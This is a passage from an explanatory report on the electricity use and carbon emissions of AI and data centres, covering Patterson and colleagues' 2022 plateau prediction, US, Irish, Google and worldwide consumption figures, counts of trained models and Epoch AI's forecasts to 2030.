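| Map | Picks a place with clean electricity | 5–10 times less carbon |

The first three save electricity, and the fourth saves only carbon. Multiplying the low ends together gives 14 times less electricity and 70 times less carbon, while multiplying the high ends gives 100 times less electricity and 1,000 times less carbon. The paper's headline claims of "up to 100x" and "up to 1000x" are the high ends.

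Their main example came close to those limits. It starts with a Transformer trained in 2017 on P100 GPUs in an average data centre. By 2021, a design called Primer reached the same quality 4.2 times faster, Google's TPU v4 chips used 13.7 times less energy than the P100s, and Google's lower PUE reduced energy use by another factor of 1.4. Together, these changes cut electricity use 83-fold. With clean power in the chosen location, emissions fell 747-fold.

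The starting point makes the savings look larger, because the P100 was a chip optimised for graphics. A company that was already training on specialised chips in an efficient data centre had much less to gain. From TPU v2 to TPU v4, hardware improved 2.4-fold. Several of these savings, like those of the 2010s, can happen only once.

### GPT-3 and GLaM

The second example compares two large language models of different quality. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them to process every token. OpenAI trained it on V100 GPUs in a Microsoft data centre. The run took 405 chip-years and used 1,287 MWh, about 0.012% of Microsoft's electricity use in 2020.

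Google's GLaM, from 2021, has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 8% of them, about 95 billion, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. GLaM scored higher than GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less electricity to train. Google also trained it in Oklahoma, where the electricity supply emitted about five times less carbon per unit of energy, so its training emissions were 14 times lower.

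Most of that 14-fold cut therefore came from the location. Patterson and colleagues also estimate that GLaM would have needed half the time and energy if Google had stopped training it once it matched GPT-3. The design and the chips could then have cut energy use 5.6-fold, but Google kept training to get a better model, so the actual cut was 2.8-fold.

The comparison leaves out the growth in energy use that led to GPT-3. The larger Transformer of 2017 took 316 kWh to train on P100s, and GPT-3 took about 4,000 times as much electricity three years later. Computation rose nearly 20,000-fold, while efficiency, including the lower PUE, improved about fivefold. The two models had very different purposes, so they don't establish a trend, but they show that one decision to build a larger model can outweigh several years of efficiency gains.

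### A steady share of a growing total

The strongest evidence for a plateau came from Google's data centres. For one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, Patterson and colleagues added up the electricity used by all the company's TPUs and GPUs and the servers and network equipment attached to them, and estimated how much its CPUs used to run models. Each time, machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of Google's energy use, and most of that went to inference.

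No large cloud company had published such a figure before, and it covers everything from early experiments to finished products. If anything, it is slightly too high, because it includes some software that also does other work. The share is surprisingly small, given that machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of the FLOP at Google. But FLOP are a poor guide to energy use across different kinds of work, since fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one simple arithmetic operation.

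Machine learning's electricity use can keep rising even if its share of Google's total stays steady. Google used 12.2 TWh in 2019 and 15.4 TWh in 2020, an increase of 26%. If machine learning kept the same share, its use also rose by 26%, and at that rate it would double every three years. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that it grew about as fast as Google's total, which has kept rising since. The share could also have grown by half, from 10 to 15%, and stayed within the reported range. But the data rule out growth anywhere near tenfold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs had been growing before 2018.

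### What the prediction depended on

Patterson and colleagues predicted that "if all ML communities embrace these best practices", the total carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink before the end of the decade. People often remember this as a forecast that AI's electricity use would stop growing, which is a much stronger claim.

The prediction covers only carbon emissions from training, and up to a factor of ten of the predicted saving comes from switching to cleaner electricity. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that most neural-network computing went to inference, and in their 2021 paper Patterson and colleagues cited estimates of 80 to 90% from NVIDIA and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. They pointed out that it may make sense for a company to use more energy on training. If training takes 10% of the energy and inference 90%, doubling the training energy to get a model that uses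 20% less energy to run reduces the total by 8%. Training could also become cleaner every year while growing use of the models raises the total.

Patterson and colleagues did not forecast how many models people would train or how large they would be. They assumed, in effect, that the product of the two would grow more slowly than efficiency improved. If nobody followed the four practices in 2022 and everybody did by 2030, with no other improvement, their ranges imply that electricity for training would stay flat if the amount of training grew by 39 to 78% a year. The amount of training here is measured by the electricity it would have used with the old methods. For emissions, the break-even growth is 70 to 137% a year.

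At some rates of growth, emissions fall while electricity use rises. If the amount of training doubled every year, it would grow 256-fold in eight years. With the largest claimed savings, emissions would then be about a quarter of their starting level, and electricity use about two and a half times its starting level.

These break-even rates could be too low, since chips and algorithms would keep improving after everyone had adopted the practices. They could also be too high, because Google and other large developers did much of the training and already followed most of the practices in 2022. Either way, the largest runs had grown roughly tenfold a year until 2018, far faster than any of these rates, so the prediction could hold only if the slowdown after 2018 lasted.

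There were some reasons to expect a plateau. Patterson and colleagues suggested that budgets limit energy use as well as spending, and at the time they did. Thompson and colleagues report that OpenAI found a mistake in its implementation of GPT-3 but didn't fix it because retraining the model would have cost too much. However, larger budgets would allow energy use to rise.

Reviewers of the 2021 paper doubted whether everyone could use the clean sites at once. They argued that a company training its model in a green data centre may just push other work into a dirtier one. Patterson and colleagues answered that data centres have idle capacity, that cloud companies own land for more buildings, and that long-term contracts with wind and solar farms pay for new supply. This is a good answer about carbon, but it suggests that electricity use will rise, since it relies on companies building more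 data centres and more power plants to run them.

Efficiency gains can also directly increase the amount of training. This extra use, called a rebound effect, cancels part or all of the saving. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues conceded that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use, but judged this "a better risk than to continue using inefficient models". That is reasonable advice to a developer, but they didn't estimate the size of the rebound, which is one of the main unknowns in forecasting total energy use.

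### Evidence of growth

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022), first released in October 2021, examined the environmental impact of data handling, experimentation, training and inference in machine learning at Facebook, now Meta. By contrast, it reported "super-linear growth" in data, models and infrastructure capacity, meaning that each was growing at an increasing pace. Efficiency gains can offset growth in data and models, at least for a while. Growth in infrastructure is harder to reconcile with a plateau, because it means that the company was adding machines even after any efficiency gains.

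Facebook's and Google's accounts are consistent, because both companies were expanding. Google reported a steady share of a growing total, and its electricity use rose by a quarter in a year, so it was also adding equipment quickly. Patterson and colleagues emphasised how much faster the expansion would have been without efficiency gains.

Evidence from individual models was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023) collected emissions estimates for 95 models from a nine-year period and found no consistent rise within each type of task. For machine translation, emissions peaked in 2019 and then fell. These findings give some support to the prediction of a plateau, but the sample may not represent the field, and comparisons within a task type can't measure growth from people training more models or moving on to more demanding tasks.

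Studies of the most prominent models have since found a clear rise in the impact of training. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) estimated this impact for the notable models in Epoch AI's database and concluded that efficiency measures had not stopped its growth, a result "consistent with rebound effect" because developers used the gains to build larger models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reached the same conclusion for language models. Lists of notable models favour large ones, so neither study measures the whole field, and the prediction could still come true by 2030. But large runs use a big share of training electricity, and their use has been rising rather than levelling off.

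The two later studies also include the manufacture of the hardware, which Patterson and colleagues left out. Part of the efficiency gain comes from replacing chips with newer ones, sometimes before the old ones wear out. *How Green Can AI Be?* found that the environmental impact of producing a graphics card had risen continuously, so a data centre that often replaces its chips can use less electricity for the same work while shifting some of the environmental damage to manufacturing.

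## 2018–2025: data-centre electricity use starts rising again

Data centres' total electricity use was already rising when Patterson and colleagues made their prediction in 2022. US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Their share of the country's electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. These estimates come from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the sequel to the 2016 Berkeley report. Koomey and Masanet, who had measured the plateau, also worked on the 2024 report.

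The 2016 report projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, but they passed that figure in 2018. Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the rise of AI in any of their 2016 scenarios.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Nobody meters US data centres as a group, so Shehabi and colleagues again estimated the number of machines from yearly shipments and an assumed working life, then multiplied it by the power each type draws and by a PUE. This time they modelled AI servers separately, with an average power that depends on how much of the year they spend working. They also simulated the PUE of each type of building from its cooling system and local weather records.

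The estimated number of servers in use depends heavily on how long servers are assumed to last. Smith and colleagues, who updated the study in June 2026, assume that ordinary servers lasted 4.4 years up to 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023. With constant shipments, that change alone would eventually raise the number in use by 30%. They estimate that the number in the United States rose 90%, from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, so part of the increase may come from companies keeping old machines longer.

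The update's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is 4.7% of the country's electricity and 14% more than in 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023, 8 TWh below the first edition's estimate. Smith and colleagues lowered the 2023 estimate mainly because market researchers had cut their figures for GPU shipments, and because industry experts told them that AI servers used for inference are idle more often than they had assumed. They estimate that use grew by another 22% in 2025, but this is partly a forecast because their main shipment data end in September 2025.

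For 2028, the 2024 study gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7 to 12% of US electricity. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how many GPUs companies will install and how heavily they will use them. Even the low end is 85% above the 2023 estimate. Smith and colleagues' central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of the range.

### AI caused less than half of the US increase up to 2023

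The table below divides up the increase using Shehabi and colleagues' estimates for each type of equipment. Its figures are rounded, and the row above the total is what remains after subtracting servers and storage.

| US electricity use (TWh) | Mid-2010s | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers with GPUs | under 2 | over 40 | about 40 |
| Conventional servers | about 30 | nearly 60 | about 30 |
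| Storage | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Networks, cooling and other overhead | about 23 | about 60 | about 37 |
| Total | about 60 | 176 | about 116 |

AI servers directly account for about a third of the increase. They also need cooling, so their full share depends on how much of it is attributed to them. At the PUE of 1.145 that Smith and colleagues give for AI sites, AI accounts for 46 TWh, or 40%. At the 2023 average of 1.4 for all US data centres, it accounts for 56 TWh, or 48%. The later edition's 8 TWh reduction was mostly in AI use, which would lower both shares by about five percentage points. Ordinary computing therefore caused more than half of the increase.

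Electricity use by US data centres would have started rising again even without AI, though more slowly. The electricity used by conventional servers had stayed nearly level for years, then roughly doubled between 2017 and 2023. AI is the usual explanation for the end of the plateau, and Shehabi and colleagues emphasise AI servers, whose electricity use grew fastest, from almost nothing to more than a fifth of the data-centre total.

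The balance has probably shifted since 2023. Smith and colleagues attribute the 14% rise in 2024 to the continued installation of AI chips, whose numbers and power ratings were both increasing.

### Why the savings of the 2010s no longer offset growth

Data centres kept getting more efficient. The average US PUE fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, which cut the electricity needed for a given amount of equipment by an eighth. But the electricity used by the equipment itself more than tripled over the same period.

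Growth at that speed would soon cancel out the remaining possible improvement in PUE. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's data centres, the first time in six years it had been below 1.10. If every US data centre had cut its PUE from 1.4 to 1.09 in 2023, their total electricity use would have fallen by about 22%. With use growing by 18% a year, it would have returned to its old level in about eighteen months.

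Most of the work had also already moved to large sites. Companies' own data centres used over 60% of US server electricity in 2014 but about 10% in 2023. By then, hyperscale sites and colocation sites, where companies rent space for their servers, used almost 80%. If moving the last 10% to hyperscale sites saved four-fifths of its electricity, as in the example from the 2010s above, total server electricity use would fall by 8%, or about six months of growth.

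Conventional servers had fewer savings of this kind left, which helps explain why their electricity use began to rise. Virtualisation had limited growth in the number of servers worldwide to 30% over the eight years to 2018. In the United States, the number of servers without AI chips then grew by more than 60%, from about 16 million in 2018 to nearly 27 million in 2024.

Companies installed AI servers in addition to these machines. AI servers mostly do new work, such as training language models and answering chatbot requests, so a company that installs one can seldom switch off an older server. They also use far more power than older servers. Smith and colleagues expect an average server with eight GPUs to draw more than 4 kilowatts in 2026, averaged over the year. That is as much as a dozen typical volume servers of the 2010s running at full power.

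### The world total

Estimates suggest that worldwide data-centre electricity use started rising again at about the same time as US use. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide use at about 415 TWh in 2024, after growth of 12% a year since 2017. That growth rate implies about 188 TWh in 2017, fairly close to the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues estimated for 2018. Tanner and colleagues also put the US share in 2024 at 45%, or 187 TWh, close to the Berkeley figure of 192 TWh.

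Growth then sped up. The IEA puts data-centre electricity use in 2025 at 485 TWh, 17% more than in 2024. Use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, while total electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

The estimate of AI's share of the 70 TWh increase depends on how much of all data-centre electricity AI-focused sites used. If they used 20% in 2025, their consumption rose from 65 TWh in 2024 to about 97 TWh, and those 32 TWh were 46% of the increase. If they used 30%, they added about 49 TWh, or 69% of the increase. A fair guess is that AI accounted for roughly half to two-thirds, though AI-focused sites are only a rough proxy for AI.

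On either assumption, electricity use at the other data centres also grew faster than overall electricity demand, rising 11% in the first case and 7% in the second. It would have grown by only 3% if AI-focused sites had used 38% of data-centre electricity in 2025. That share is probably too high, since Gartner puts AI-optimised servers at 31% even in 2026, although its figure excludes their cooling.

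### Why estimates for the same year differ

IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports Gartner's figure of 447 TWh for 2025. That is 38 TWh below the IEA's figure, a difference more than half the size of that year's growth.

Differences of this size are normal for estimates based on equipment counts. The Berkeley researchers lowered their own figure for 2014 by about 14% between the 2016 and 2024 editions. New data showed that slightly fewer servers had been shipped, and that more of them were in small company data centres, where they were less busy and so drew less power. The researchers had also overestimated the power of the largest servers by extending an old trend for too long. Finally, they lowered the PUE, partly because their new model assumes that cooling systems work as designed. They admit that this is rarely true, so the newer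 figure may be somewhat too low.

AI chips are especially hard to count. Google and Amazon design some of their own, and seldom disclose how many they install. The 2024 Berkeley study counted only GPUs. The 2026 edition adds these custom chips, which made up 27% of the AI chips shipped in 2024. But it counts every one in the world as if it were in the United States, because nobody knows how many are elsewhere.

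Estimates can also differ in what they include. The Berkeley totals leave out cryptocurrency mining, which runs on specialised machines. Shehabi and colleagues cite a US government estimate that mining in the US used about 70 TWh in 2023. Including it would have raised that year's total by 40%.

Gartner's power figure for 2025, 104 GW, can't be used to determine total electricity use, because drawing 104 GW all year would use 911 TWh, about twice Gartner's own electricity estimate.

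For these reasons, a growth rate should come from a single series. Combining 415 TWh for 2024 with Gartner's 447 TWh for 2025 gives growth of 8%, less than half the IEA's 17%.

### Metered electricity in Ireland

Ireland is one of the few countries with official meter readings of data-centre electricity use. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) identifies data centres among the country's electricity customers by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and checking what the biggest users do. The data centres' electricity is metered, so the figures don't depend on assumptions about server lifetimes or idle power.

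| Year | Irish data centres (GWh) | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

Data centres in Ireland used six times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2015, which is growth of 20% a year. All other customers together used 8% more, so data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in the country's metered electricity use.

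The growth in Irish data centres' electricity use doesn't match the timing of the AI boom. Their use rose by 76% between 2015 and 2018, when worldwide use was supposedly flat. Growth peaked at over 30% a year in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and slowed to 10% in both 2024 and 2025, while growth elsewhere was speeding up.

Ireland's early growth is compatible with a worldwide plateau because the CSO's data-centre figure excludes servers in offices, whose electricity is counted under the office's account. If a company moves work from an office server to a cloud data centre near Dublin, the CSO's figure rises, even if the move saves electricity overall. If the company was in Germany, the whole saving occurs there. Ireland's figures show that the electricity use of large data centres rose steeply and can account for most of a small country's growth in demand, but they are much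 weaker evidence about the world total.

### Google's electricity use

Electricity use at Google's data centres also grew throughout the plateau, from an estimated 4 TWh in 2014 to 14.4 TWh in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. That is about 24% a year. As in Ireland, some of the growth came from work that had previously run on less efficient machines elsewhere.

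Growth in Google's electricity use slowed to 17% in 2023, then rose to 27% in 2024. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that use grew 38% in 2025, to 42 TWh. That increase of almost 12 TWh is about a sixth of the IEA's estimate of the worldwide increase in data-centre electricity use. Google attributes the 2024 rise to its cloud business, Search and YouTube as well as AI.

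These figures are more reliable than the national estimates. According to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, calculates its electricity use mostly from invoices, utility bills and meter readings, and estimates it from floor area where it has no such records. The 42 TWh is for data centres, while New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives a company total that includes offices, and the 44.0 TWh that Ernst & Young reviewed also includes fuels. Alphabet counts emissions from cooling at rented colocation sites as supply-chain emissions, so its own electricity total probably excludes that cooling.

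Google says its data centres delivered more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as five years earlier, an improvement of about 43% a year. Much of this came from its specialised AI chips. Google's total electricity use still rose 2.6-fold, from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 32.1 TWh in 2024. If both figures are right, Google did about sixteen times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 74% a year.

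By comparison, electricity use per compute instance fell by 20% a year worldwide from 2010 to 2018, an efficiency gain of 25% a year. The two measures of computing are too different to compare exactly, and specialised chips are good at only some kinds of work. Still, there is no sign that Google's efficiency improved more slowly than efficiency worldwide did in the plateau years. Google's electricity use rose because its computing grew even faster than its efficiency.

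### Testing the 2022 prediction

Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon emissions of training would level off and then shrink by 2030 if everyone adopted their four practices. Google's totals cover all its computing, not just training, so they are only an indirect test of that prediction.

Google's electricity figures are strong evidence against the popular version of the prediction, in which AI's electricity use would stop growing. Machine learning used 10 to 15% of Google's 15.4 TWh in 2020, or 1.5 to 2.3 TWh. Google's total rose to 43.6 TWh in 2025, so machine learning's share would have had to fall to between 3.5 and 5.3% for its use not to grow. That is very unlikely, because Google was rapidly building AI infrastructure that year. If the share had stayed the same, machine learning's electricity use would have nearly tripled.

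The best evidence for the prediction was that machine learning's share of Google's electricity use held steady from 2019 to 2021. Checking whether it stayed steady after that would require a newer breakdown of Google's electricity use. But in the United States as a whole, Shehabi and colleagues' figures show AI servers with GPUs rising from about 3% of data-centre electricity use in 2017 to more than a fifth in 2023, not counting their cooling. Google had adopted machine learning earlier than most companies, so its steady share was a poor guide to what would happen when others adopted it too.

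The recent record on carbon is more favourable. In 2024 Google's data-centre energy emissions fell by 12% while the data centres' electricity use rose by 27%. Google's chief sustainability officer reports in Brandt (2026), *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, that the company's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 although its electricity demand rose by 37%. But Google's own chart shows that emissions from its energy use had roughly quadrupled, from 0.8 million tonnes in 2019 to 3.4 million in 2023, before they fell to 3.1 million in 2024.

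These figures also depend on the accounting method. The market-based method lets a company lower its reported emissions by signing contracts for clean electricity, while the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where it operates. Ernst & Young's review gives Alphabet's 2025 emissions from purchased energy as 2.8 million tonnes by the first method and 15.1 million by the second. Google's comparable figure for 2024, without its clean-energy purchases, was 11.3 million tonnes, so by that measure emissions rose by about a third in a year. Whether Google's emissions have reached a plateau depends on how much its contracts contributed to the building of new clean power plants.

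Patterson and colleagues left out manufacturing, which matters more now. Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25% in 2025. Brandt attributes the rise partly to the scale of Google's new AI infrastructure and partly to suppliers in Asia that have little clean electricity.

The prediction can still come true by 2030, and its condition, that everyone adopt the four practices, was never fully met. But the industry did adopt much of what Patterson and colleagues recommended. Most US computing now takes place in hyperscale and colocation sites, and millions of specialised AI chips are in use, yet data-centre electricity use nearly tripled between 2014 and 2023. The practices reduced the electricity needed for each computation but didn't limit how many computations companies would pay for. If training emissions do fall by 2030, cleaner electricity will probably be the main reason.

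## 2023–2026: how many models are trained, and forecasts to 2030

Public counts of trained models differ enormously because they cover different sets of models. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. Epoch AI's list of notable models has about a hundred from 2025, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models, from any year, that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

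### Three million public models

Developers uploaded about 321,000 models to Hugging Face in 2023, 751,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025, according to quarterly figures in *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. They had uploaded about 31,000 in the last quarter of 2022. AI World (2025), a website that tracks AI development, links the faster growth in 2024 to easier tools and the spread of small fine-tuned models, which let more people make their own versions.

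The total nearly doubled in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), but has grown more slowly since. It rose from 2.43 million at the start of 2026 to 2.96 million at the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures. With the October total included, the net gain is about 77,000 models a month, compared with 98,000 uploads a month in 2025. Deletions may explain some of the difference, since they reduce the net gain but deleted models may still count as uploads. Even so, uploads have not kept growing as steeply as they did in the previous three years.

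Most of these models get almost no use. Users have downloaded 85.6% of them fewer than 200 times each, while about 44,000 models (1.5%) account for 99.2% of all downloads. The little-used models still add to total electricity use, because training a model takes the same amount of electricity however often it is downloaded.

Copies are a better reason to discount the total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large Chinese language model, appeared three times among the models trending on Hugging Face in late October 2026: as the developer's release, a compressed version, and a version someone had edited to stop it from refusing requests. Together they probably represent one large training run and very little further training.

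Hugging Face has published partial figures on derivatives, which are models that build on other models. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, quotes Hugging Face's summer report as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. The Qwen count is 2.6 times that for Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Together, these three groups of derivatives make up about a tenth of the models on the site. By the end of November, the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). But these figures include file conversions as well as fine-tuned models. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions and versions ready for fine-tuning.

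### Notable models and the largest runs

The annual number of notable models has stopped rising in the published data. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, counts 50 from 2020, 91 from 2022, 119 from 2023, 98 from 2024 and 95 from 2025.

The recent fall in the count is probably due to late reporting. The chapter uses a February 2026 copy of the database and gives 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. The summary on Stanford HAI's website gives 59 and 35. If other countries' numbers rose in proportion, the 2025 total would be about 112. Some models also take years to collect the citations they need to qualify as notable. The count is therefore better described as roughly flat since 2023.

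Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of those. Ten years ago, universities produced a large share of notable models. A model now usually counts as notable because it is expensive to train or widely used, and few universities can afford to train such a model.

Counting the largest models is harder because their developers disclose little about them. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched recent releases, test leaderboards and popular downloads. Where a developer gave no details, Epoch AI estimated the training computing from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose training computing was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only nine of the 33 models on its list have estimates that Epoch AI labels high-precision, and another 22 models might also belong on the list. The first known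 model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained with about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released in February 2025.

### Models and runs that no catalogue lists

Lists of notable models omit many models, even among those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs far more than a hobbyist can spend. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above this level. It considered 156 of them notable and had specific compute estimates for only 84.

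Many more models never become public. A bank may train a model to detect fraud, and a shop may train one to recommend products, then retrain it every night on new sales. Neither has any reason to publish its model. Epoch AI's database covers only what developers, researchers or the press make public, and Hugging Face's catalogue covers only what people choose to upload.

Counts of new models also leave out discarded training runs. Developing Strubell and colleagues' language-analysis model took thousands of training jobs. If other projects need anywhere near that many, the number of training runs in a year is many times the number of new models.

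### A few models use most of the computing

These gaps matter less for electricity use, because a few models use most of the computing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, added up the computing used to train each year's notable models. The 2023 total was 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model, used 5 × 10²⁵, or 37%. Models that used at least a tenth as much computing as Gemini Ultra, including Gemini Ultra itself, accounted for 90% of the total. Those that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for 8.6%, and the rest for about 1%.

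They found a similar pattern in every year from 2017 to 2023, and it fits a simple formula:

share of computing used by models up to a fraction *x* of the largest = *x*ᵏ

The exponent *k* was between 0.9 and 1.1. If it is exactly 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest together account for 10% of the computing, and those less than a hundredth its size account for 1%.

Small models seldom qualify as notable, so the sample is biased and the true distribution must be less extreme. Kumar and Manning suggest lowering *k* to allow for this. Lowering it to 0.5 is a big correction, but models within a factor of ten of the largest still use 68% of the computing, and those below a hundredth of its size use 10%.

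Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, emitted 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than Wang and colleagues estimate for thousands of popular Hugging Face models combined. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two totals were probably similar in scale.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models of each size up to 2030. It counts only models with a new training run. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

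The projection has six inputs. Three of them determine the size of the largest run in a given year:

largest run = spending on hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run in seconds

For example, Epoch AI begins with the largest cluster of chips at the start of 2025, which cost about $3 billion. An H100, the standard AI chip of the time, cost $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each runs for 100 days at 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the training run totals 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). That is reasonably close to the 4.6 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok-3, whose cluster cost about $4 billion.

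The other three inputs describe the rest of the models: how many notable models developers release in a year, how many of them use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run, and how computing was distributed across past models. To estimate that distribution, Epoch AI expressed the computing of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run at the time. Most models used far less computing than the largest run, and a few used nearly as much.

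To project 2030 in the median scenario, the program reshapes this historical distribution so that 11 of that year's 162 models are near the top. It then draws 162 fractions from it at random, multiplies each by the projected compute of the largest run, and counts how many exceed a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. It repeats the draw many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and adds up the counts from successive years.

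| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, near the largest run | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes past trends continue, including growth of 18% a year in the number of notable models. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending, and the number of notable models grows by three or four a year. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

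In 2025, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP was at the frontier, so the number of models above that level depended on how many developers could afford one. By 2030, in the median scenario, a run of that size is ordinary for a notable model, and the count depends more on the total number of notable models. Throughout the period, the count also depends on how training compute is distributed across models, and basing that distribution on an unusual past year can change the count by a factor of two.

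Epoch AI tested the method by withholding recent data. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four thresholds in 2024 with an average error of 5 models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These results are encouraging, but for the test Epoch AI extended the trend in training computing directly instead of deriving it from spending on hardware. The test therefore didn't check the investment input, which differs more than thirtyfold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios.

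### The projection needed too much power

In an appendix, Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough power for all these runs. It added up the FLOP of every model projected for a year, worked out how many of the best available chips would be needed if they ran all year, and multiplied by the power per chip.

The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed more power in 2030 than the researchers considered plausible, so they cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The published scenarios therefore combine extrapolation with a judgement about how much power will be available.

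After the cut, training all the notable models in the median scenario takes about 1 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030. Epoch AI expects total power capacity for AI to be around 100 GW by then, so training these models would take about half of it. The aggressive scenario takes 700 GW, which is close to the highest forecast Epoch AI found for all AI use, in a report from the research organisation RAND. Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely".

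Drawing 50 GW for a year uses 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Epoch AI presents the calculation as a rough check, not a forecast of electricity use, and a small change in the assumed growth of the largest training run would change the result a lot.

At 18% growth a year, the number of notable models released each year roughly doubles between 2026 and 2030, while the power needed to train them rises fiftyfold. Electricity per model must therefore rise about 25-fold, even after allowing for better chips, and total power would rise by about as much if the number of models stayed at its 2026 level and everything else went as projected.

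### Dividing up a stock of computing

Kumar and Manning project the total computing available for AI and divide it among models, so the models cannot together use more computing than exists. Epoch AI instead projects the largest training run and then places other models below it.

They assume that total computing grows about 4.1-fold a year. This averages two estimates: 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, the growth in computing used to train notable models from 2017 to 2023. They give the lower figure three times as much weight and admit that this choice is subjective. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40% of the total to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028, 30%. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.

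Next they divide the computing used for training among size classes, using the formula above. The program fills each class with randomly chosen models until it has used up that class's share. To set the size of the largest model, they also have to assume what share of all training computing it uses. This share was 46% in 2020, when the largest model was GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. For future years they draw it at random from a distribution that lies mostly between 5 and 50%. Low values are more likely because they expect more developers to compete to train the largest models.

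"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148). It forecasts that both totals will grow by more each year. But it expects the number of new models using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date to stay at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

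A rough calculation shows where that stable number comes from. Models in this range use 90% of the computing. Suppose the largest takes 16% of the total, which is about the middle of the assumed range, and the average model in the group is 40% as large. Then:

number near the frontier ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14

The total stock of computing doesn't appear in this equation. If it grows tenfold, the training compute of every model grows tenfold and the number of models near the top stays the same. This stability depends on the assumption that the largest model's share stays in the same range, which it may not. If ten more companies could afford frontier runs, the share would fall and the number would rise. But past data give the assumption some support, since the numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, with no clear trend.

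Epoch AI's median scenario has a similar number of models near the frontier, 11 in 2030. Under both forecasts, most of the computing would therefore go to perhaps one or two dozen training runs a year, each much larger than those of the previous generation, however many smaller models people train.

### How the forecasts compare with the counts so far

The two forecasts are close for 2026 but diverge after that. The table gives the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, taking Epoch AI's "by 2027" to mean the end of 2026.

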